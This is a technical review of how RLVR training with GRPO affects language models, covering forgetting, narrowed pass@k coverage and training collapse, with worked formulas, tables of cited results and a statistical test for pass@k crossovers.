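# Capability Loss, Narrowed Solutions and Training Collapse in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

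## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and three ways it can make one worse

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For large language models, it comes late in training. Developers first pretrain a model on a large amount of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Many then fine-tune it on example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model answers problems and the training software adjusts its weights according to the scores. For mathematics and programming, the usual form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each response by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running its code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) presented RLVR as a separate training stage, after fine-tuning on examples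 and on preferences.

The training raises scores, sometimes by a lot. *DAPO* (2025), an open system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, took a 32-billion-parameter model from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. But researchers have also reported that such training makes models worse in other respects. A model may lose abilities that the training did not touch, or solve fewer problems when it gets many tries at each, and sometimes the run itself breaks down. It is often unclear whether the training procedure deserves the blame, or whether the fault lies with the measurement, a badly chosen setting or the software. To judge that, one needs to know what a training step does to the starting model, meaning the model as it was before reinforcement learning. (Papers often call it the base model, even when it has already been through fine-tuning.)

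### One training step

Most of the studies use GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a rule for choosing the next token. A step starts with a batch of problems. For each problem the current model samples a group of complete answers, known as rollouts: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO*, and eight in many smaller experiments. A checker then marks each rollout, usually with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. (*DeepSeekMath* itself scored rollouts with a trained reward model; RLVR puts the checker in its place.)

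A mark of 1 means little on a problem that the model always gets right. GRPO therefore turns each reward R into an advantage A, which compares the rollout with the rest of its group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so even the tokens of a mistaken step get a positive advantage if the final answer is right. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

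If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the update is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that with c right answers in a group of G, the update is exactly √(c(G − c))/G times a vector that points from the wrong answers towards the right ones. For eight rollouts, the factor is 0.5 at an even split and 0.33 when one is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its answers are all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 85% at p = 0.02.

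Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. In the training logs behind *EP-GRPO* (2026), the share was 58.77%, rising from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69.25% of 800 groups were unanimous in a close variant of the algorithm, most of them with every answer wrong. The share depends on how well the problems match the model's level, so no single number is typical. *DAPO* deals with the waste by sampling extra problems and discarding the unanimous groups. This saves computation but doesn't help with problems the model almost never solves. Those problems rarely contribute to an update, while updates from all the other problems keep changing the weights that their small chance of success depends on.

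Sampling is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts (16 in *DAPO*). After the first update, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. The software keeps track of the difference with a ratio r for each token, its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a limit on this ratio that GRPO inherited. For each token the training maximizes

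min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. When the advantage is positive, raising r above 1.2 brings no further gain. When it is negative, lowering r below 0.8 brings none. Taking the minimum means that a move in the wrong direction still counts in full. Schulman and colleagues tried the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

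Because the limit is proportional to a token's current probability, it leaves unlikely tokens less room to rise than likely ones. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, r should equal 1 and the clipping should do nothing. In practice, the sampling software and the training software can compute different probabilities from the same weights, and researchers suspect this mismatch contributed to some failed runs.

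Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, defined below. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DAPO* dropped the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Even when trainers keep the penalty, they compute it on prompts from the training task, so it does not guarantee that the model keeps its broader knowledge, as Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*.

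### How supervised fine-tuning differs

Reinforcement learning is usually compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. SFT minimizes the sum of −log π(y | x) over example pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y on prompt x. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO in one formula, in which each token's gradient is multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, which trains on a fixed collection of text. GRPO trains on text the model itself generates, and its coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative.

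Training is on-policy when it uses the current model's own samples, and off-policy when it uses text from another source or from an older version of the model. Off-policy text lets SFT teach a solution that the model would never have produced, whereas GRPO cannot reinforce a solution until the model samples it. But SFT also pulls the model towards that text, however different it is from what the model would write, while GRPO works on answers to which the model already gives some probability.

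### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. At one position it is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Researchers usually average it over the positions in sampled answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats; at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. A model with entropy near zero at every position writes almost the same answer each time.

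KL divergence measures how far one distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. If P is (0.99, 0.01) and Q is (0.5, 0.5), KL(P‖Q) is 0.64 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 1.61. The penalty in GRPO puts the model being trained first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in this direction, the samples come from the model's own policy. The penalty is high when the model writes something the reference model gives a low probability, and much lower when the model stops writing something the reference model would have written. A rare solution can therefore disappear while the penalty stays low.

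Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. For a problem with success probability p it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. The true p is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average for k above 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an unbiased estimator instead. Draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

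1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With one success in ten samples, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50, where the naive formula gives 0.41.

A model's pass@k depends on its sampling settings. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8 (temperature controls how freely the software samples unlikely tokens). Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right, but a user without a checker often cannot tell which one that is.

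A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. The starting model solves problem A half the time and problem B one time in fifty. After training, it nearly always solves A and almost never solves B.

| | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

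Average accuracy almost doubles, because the gain on A adds 0.225 and the loss on B subtracts only 0.01. At 256 samples, the gain on A adds nothing, since the starting model was already certain to solve A at least once, while the loss on B lowers the score by nearly half. The trained model is ahead at three samples and behind from four onwards, a pattern known as a crossover. It can still solve B, but this now takes about 10,000 tries on average instead of 50. Further training would be unlikely to restore the ability to solve B, because only about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer to learn from.

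### Three reported losses

Forgetting is a drop in performance on tasks the model could do before the new training. Phan and colleagues compared public vision-language models tuned for reasoning with their starting models on six benchmarks that do not test reasoning. The tuned models were generally worse at perception and at handling distorted inputs, although MiMo-VL-7B-RL stayed close to its starting model. When Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics alone, it lost 7% on a perception task.

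By contrast, the range of solutions can narrow on the same task that the training improved. The model's single answers improve, but it solves fewer problems when given many tries, as the table shows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set off most of the debate. It found that starting models overtook their trained versions at large k in mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

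Training runs can also break down. In entropy collapse, entropy falls to a very low level during training and sampled answers hardly vary afterwards. *DAPO* reports this in its first GRPO runs, where the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical. Identical rollouts earn identical rewards, so such groups give no gradient. Training collapse is a sharp and lasting fall in reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model whose pass@1 had fallen to 0.02 after 200 steps. At that level, about 85% of groups of eight give no gradient, so the model hardly changes and its performance stays poor. Rising entropy can be a warning sign too. *DAPO* describes an unhealthy rise, along with overlong answers full of gibberish and repetition.

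A training run can show one of these problems without the others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, so the reward had not collapsed. On two harder benchmarks, pass@1 barely moved (37.3% to 37.7%), but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, a decline that the reward did not show.

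*DeepSeekMath* reports a milder case. After GRPO on questions from two English mathematics sets, the model improved on every benchmark tested, including Chinese ones outside the training data, but its pass@k did not improve. The model therefore showed no sign of forgetting, at least within mathematics, but also no gain in the range of problems it could solve. Low entropy can also do little harm to scores. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training on fewer problems led to lower entropy, but a model trained on about 600 problems performed comparably to one trained on about 17,000.

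One loss can lead to another. If pass@1 drops to 0.02, for example, pass@k will usually drop too. But a remedy for one loss may not help with the others, and evidence that the training procedure causes one is not evidence that it causes another.

### What could show that the training is to blame

The easiest evidence to gather comes from testing a published model and its starting model and comparing the results. Much of the literature on forgetting and on crossovers began this way. The comparison is useful for detecting a difference but poor for identifying its cause, because the published model may have gone through several training stages on different data, and the test may treat the two models unequally. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that the limit on answer length can by itself create, hide or reverse a crossover, because starting models reach the limit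 more often.

Controlled runs remove many of these doubts. The experimenter trains copies of one starting model with different methods and tests them all the same way. Yang did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Models trained with four versions of GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 samples per problem and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a copy trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout. This is much stronger evidence against GRPO than results from any number of published models, though it comes from one small starting model. It also does not show which part of GRPO causes the damage, because GRPO and SFT differ both in where their text comes from and in how they weight it.

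To test what causes a loss, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and see whether the loss changes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues suspected updates on problems that the model could already solve. When they restricted training to problems with no correct rollout among eight, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates produced progressively larger declines, a pattern that is hard to explain as a measurement artifact. *DAPO* raised the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28, which gave the probabilities of unlikely tokens more room to grow and kept entropy from collapsing. The effect on accuracy is less clear because the team added its changes cumulatively, raising the AIME score from 30 to 50 points. The score rose from 36 to 38 when the higher bound was added, but the bound might have a different effect on its own.

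## Reports that starting models overtake trained models when many answers are sampled

A trained model can score higher on average because it solves problems it could not solve before, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing trained models with their starting models at large k, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of dozens or hundreds of sampled answers is correct. Most of the trained models came from other research groups, so the comparison covered several model families and training recipes.

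### What Yue and colleagues measured

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, all of which SimpleRLZoo had trained with GRPO on GSM8K (school-level problems) and MATH (competition-level problems). They added two models with strong results on AIME 2024, Oat-Zero-7B and the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO*. The starting models for all of these had only been pretrained, while those for programming and visual reasoning had already been fine-tuned to some extent. The programming models were CodeR1 and DeepCoder. For visual reasoning, the team trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on geometry problems.

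Each trained model and its starting model got the same prompt, with no worked examples. The team sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and limited each to 16,384 tokens (about twice that for DeepCoder). They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small ones, such as AIME 2024.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples in all three fields. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and the *DAPO* model began nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind.

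Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from a competition set called Omni-MATH, and tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same set. All figures are percentages:

| | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
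| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell at every checkpoint. On the test problems, those 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Because only the amount of training changed, this is better evidence than the comparison of public models, though it comes from a single run.

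Yue and colleagues used the same setup to compare six algorithms: GRPO, PPO (the older method from which GRPO takes its clipping), RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and the algorithm from *DAPO*. Their results were similar. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 for all six was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of how far training is from making full use of what the starting model can already solve. The comparison gives weaker evidence of a loss in coverage, which is the share of problems a model can solve within a given number of tries. Pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six algorithms were slightly ahead of the starting model's 69.1%. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, all six were ahead. The GRPO figures in this comparison match those of step 150 above, before most of the decline.

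### Were the solutions already there?

Besides reporting a crossover, Yue and colleagues argued that the starting models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and they supported this in several ways.

One analysis used the success rate on each problem separately. After training, there were more Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time and fewer that it solved only 10% or 20% of the time, but there were also more that it never solved. The model now often solved some problems it had rarely solved before, and no longer solved others.

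They also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The perplexity test asks how surprising a trained model's answer would be to its starting model. For an answer of T tokens to a problem x, perplexity is

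PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) )

Perplexity equals 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less expected. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the starting model's own answers, which suggests that the starting model would readily write similar answers. The test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so one very unlikely token may barely change it. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by just 1.4% compared with a token the model was sure of, but makes the whole answer a million times less likely.

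A model may reason badly and still reach the right number by luck, which matters when it has hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that looked guessable. The starting model then had sound reasoning on five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous seventh, and the trained model on four of six. In visual reasoning, both had it on seven of eight. The starting models were checked on only about 40 problems in total, with just seven from AIME, where guessing is the greater worry. The programming results are stronger evidence against luck, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

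Lower entropy was another suspect, but raising the trained model's temperature to match its starting model's entropy did not close the gap.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which is SFT on answers written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its starting model along the whole pass@k curve. This shows that pass@k at large k can detect a gain when there is one. The result does not isolate the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the distilled model had a powerful teacher and different training data.

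### Longer training

One reply was that the training runs had been too short and had covered too few kinds of task. ProRL, a recipe that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, trains for much longer and on a mixture of tasks. It starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already reasons at length, and uses GRPO with several additions to keep entropy from collapsing. One addition is a KL penalty whose reference model the trainers periodically replace so that the trained model can keep changing. Liu and colleagues argued that crossovers occur in domains where the starting model is already well trained, and that RLVR can expand what a model solves in other domains.

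Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this with at least 1,024 samples in nearly every comparison. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model solved 96% of problems with one sample and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved every problem with 2,048 samples. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of samples tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% with one sample, against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 samples it solved 30%, against 40%. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 samples, it solved 83.3% and the starting model solved 93.3%, a difference of three problems.

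They also counted the questions gained and lost through training, out of the full set of 3,404. A later version, ProRL v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model did. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics. Liu and colleagues were therefore right that longer and broader training can let a model solve new problems, mostly outside mathematics, but on these tests the model lost more questions than it gained.

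### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct answer to a given problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that lucky guesses like these inflate the starting models' scores at large k. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

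There was too much reasoning for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged every chain several times. Wen and colleagues reported scores under three rules, which accepted a chain if one verdict, a majority, or all of them were favourable, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They compared the *DAPO* model with its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, at up to 1,024 samples. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as in other reports. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, whose problems were released after the starting model's training data was collected.

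The new measure made less difference on the other three benchmarks. Training had little visible effect on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the starting model soon found sound solutions, and showed no benefit on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. These results come from one pair of models, and a judge that is itself a language model may favour the way trained models write. The objection is strong for AIME but doesn't explain the crossovers in programming.

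Wen and colleagues also explained why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to 1.46 and −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more likely. But these are averages, and the training still reinforces a flawed rollout that gets lucky. When the team repeated the *DAPO* training, accuracy on the easier training problems was close to 100% after 180 steps, while a substantial share of the right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The argument also concerns problems in the training set on which the model sometimes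 succeeds. It leaves open what happens to rare solutions of other problems.

### A trained model that stays ahead

The clearest exception to the crossover involves a different kind of task: turning a programming problem into a formal specification, a precise statement of what a correct program must do, written in the proof language Lean. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 19,500 examples and used the result as its starting model. One pass of reinforcement learning through 13,637 tasks then raised the model's pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

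The trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 256, where it reached 96.3% against 85.7%. It did better with eight samples (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model was still improving at k = 256, and the gap had narrowed to 10.6 points from 13.0 at k = 128. The starting model might overtake the trained model at some much larger k, but the trained model had only 11 problems left to solve.

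It is unclear why this run escaped the usual pattern. A weak starting model can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model started with an even lower pass@1 and still lost coverage. The reward may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, for example, to outputs that compiled but failed their tests, or that passed the tests but fell short on quality. In 37% of the specification-writing groups, no rollout passed every check. With partial credit, the rewards still differed in 87.9% of those groups, so the model could learn from problems that would have taught it nothing under a right-or-wrong reward. The run also included practice at repairing failed attempts, and the pass@k comparison does not separate the effect of this practice from that of the reward.

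Language models acted as judges in both the reward and the test, so some of the gain could reflect biases in those judges. Those biases probably don't explain most of it, because human reviewers agreed with 90 of 100 accepted specifications. Pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that checks specifications against reference versions.

### Splitting the gain in average accuracy

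Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, split the gain at k = 1 into two parts. Every test limits answer length, and an answer that runs past the limit scores zero. Pass@1 is therefore the share of answers that finish in time multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right, which Yang calls reliability. Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 0.48 to 0.765, with 0.255 of the gain coming from finishing more often and 0.03 from higher reliability.

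Yang's third part, called reach, measures newly solved problems. Yang adds up the trained model's accuracy on problems where the starting model finished all eight samples and got every one wrong, then subtracts the same sum with the two models swapped. The subtraction matters because either model can miss a problem eight times by bad luck.

The study covered 20 public models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of physics problems and two sets of math problems. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all its physics answers at the length limit used in training, and reliability rose in all 16. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets.

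Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting models solved 87 of the first 121 when given 56 more samples each. Most of the others were excluded after both models answered again, or because the answers differed only in form. That left five genuine new solutions among the 144, two of them from ProRL v2.

The study defines reach strictly. If the starting model never got a problem right but left even one sample unfinished, the trained model's success there counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most of the models, and about a third where the starting model often hit the length limit. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. The 20 trained models also came from only seven starting models, all already able to reason at length, so there may have been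 less left to discover. Eight samples per problem are too few to show whether coverage shrinks at k = 256. The study does show that a large rise in pass@1 can come almost entirely from problems the starting model could already solve.

### Losing coverage and learning nothing new are different claims

Yue and colleagues drew two conclusions, and later discussion often merges them. One is that training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve within a given number of tries. The other is that training teaches the model nothing new. A model could keep everything it had and add nothing, or lose a hundred problems while gaining fifty. Counts of individual problems make the difference visible:

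| Comparison | Solved only by the starting model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 (Yue and colleagues) | 4 | 0 |
| CodeR1 on about 50 LiveCodeBench problems (Yue and colleagues) | 4 | 1 |
| ProRL v2 on 3,404 questions (Wu and colleagues) | 175 | 48 |
| 27-billion-parameter model on 300 specifications (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | 33 |

The first three rows are consistent with the claim that coverage shrinks, which has broad support from results on models trained for mathematics. The last row shows that coverage does not always shrink. The claim that nothing new is learned is weaker, since even ProRL v2, which has a large net loss, has 48 questions that are evidence against it.

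How serious this problem is depends on what counts as a "new" solution. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so no solution is strictly absent from the starting model. Anyone claiming that a solution is new therefore has to specify a number of tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, judging each model by its single most likely answer. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But it also solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random try, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

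Experiments with artificial tasks show more clearly what reinforcement learning adds, because the researchers know what the model saw beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from examples to solve arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning then taught the model that knew both methods which one suited which problem. The model that knew only the forward method made no progress on problems that needed backward reasoning. This fits the view that reinforcement learning only selects among methods a model already knows.

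Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a string to a given symbol. Many of the problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, while the trained model solved some of them in 16 tries. The trained model had learned to combine several rules into one valid step.

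The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit, so it had the basic skill but lacked the room to solve longer problems. On four harder levels of 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 with 16 tries, while the starting model rarely succeeded even with 1,024. With a longer limit, the starting model might well have reached the same answers one step at a time. The trained model's shortcuts were more clearly new than its answers. One of them had appeared in no example and no training problem had required it, yet the trained model applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

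## How token limits and sampling noise affect the comparison

Most reports of a crossover rest on a plot in which two pass@k curves cross. The curves can cross by chance, because they are estimated from a limited set of problems and answers. They can also cross if the cap on answer length lowers one model's score more than the other's. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang developed a statistical test for crossovers, measured the effect of the cap, and re-examined several of the models from the original reports.

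### Why a visible crossing is weak evidence

Every point on a model's curve is computed from the same counts of right and wrong answers, so neighbouring points rise and fall almost together. If chance puts the trained model behind the starting model at k = 60, it will very probably be behind at 61 and 62 too. A trained model's curve that stays below the starting model's from k = 60 to k = 128 therefore doesn't provide 69 separate confirmations. Separate error bars at each k are not enough to show that the curves cross, because that claim concerns two values of k at once, and a crossing could appear by chance at any of dozens of values.

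At large k, the gap also depends on only a few problems. When k equals the number of samples n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was right and 0 otherwise. The gap between the models is then the number of problems that only the trained model solved, minus the number that only the starting model solved, divided by the size of the benchmark. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so this applies to the right-hand end of their plots. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the whole gap came from four problems that only the starting model solved. If losses and gains were equally likely, one model would account for all four differences one time in eight. That result is weak evidence by itself, although the study found gaps in the same direction for other models and benchmarks.

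Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from which questions a benchmark happens to contain, so taking more samples per question doesn't remove it. In an example from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), with 16 samples per problem, the starting model solved 22 of 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and the trained model solved 25, a gap of three. On 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, they solved 14 and 23, a gap of nine.

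Prediction noise can be large too. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) selected problems by difficulty twice with the same settings, and about one in eight of the selected problems appeared in only one of the two sets. For pass@k, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest k. If a model solves a problem once in 128 tries on average, its true pass@128 is 0.63, but an estimate from only 128 samples has to be 0 or 1.

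### Testing the whole curve at once

Yang's test works on the paired difference

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the starting model

with both models answering the same problems. Pairing helps because models tend to find the same problems hard, so much of the data noise cancels. Wang gives an example with 164 programming questions and models near 50% accuracy. A difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, and 8 points with pairing. With pairing and an average over many answers per question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

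The test has four steps:

1. For each problem i and each k, subtract the starting model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's. Call the result ψ_i(k). Its average over the m problems is the estimate of D(k).
2. Imitate the effect of having drawn a different set of problems. Give each problem a random weight g_i from a standard normal distribution and compute Z(k) = (1/√m) Σ g_i (ψ_i(k) − D(k)), using the estimate from step 1 for D(k). Each problem keeps its weight at every k, so neighbouring points still move together. Repeat this 4,000 times.
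3. In each repetition, find the largest value of |Z(k)|/s(k) anywhere on the curve, where s(k) is the standard deviation of ψ_i(k) across problems. Let c be the level that 95% of these maxima stay below.
4. Draw a band of ± c × s(k)/√m around the estimated curve. With enough problems, about 95% of bands built this way contain the entire true curve.

The test supports a crossover only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. In one of Yang's comparisons, c was about 2.55, compared with the usual 1.96 for a single value of k. A Bonferroni correction, which ignores the correlation between neighbouring points, would raise c to about 3.5 for 128 values and miss more real losses. Yang also ran a less demanding test for whether the trained model falls behind at one or more values of k. A model that was worse at every k would also test positive, so a positive result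 does not establish a crossover.

### Nine public models tested again

Yang applied both tests to nine published models, using 500 problems from MATH-500 and 500 from the training data of the model DeepScaleR. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing at least this much evidence of a loss if the trained model were never behind.

| Trained model | Token limit | Curves cross at | p-value for a loss | Crossover supported |
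|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 8k | k = 25 | 0.017 | Narrowly |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-14B | 8k | k = 34 | 0.15 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-32B | 8k | k = 34 | 0.050 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B | 8k | k = 74 | 0.41 | No |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16k | k = 27 | 0.029 | No |
| ProRL-1.5B | 16k | k = 56 | 0.20 | No |
| LUFFY-1.5B | 3k | Never | above 0.99 | No |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 8k | Never | above 0.99 | No |
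| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8k | Never | above 0.99 | No |

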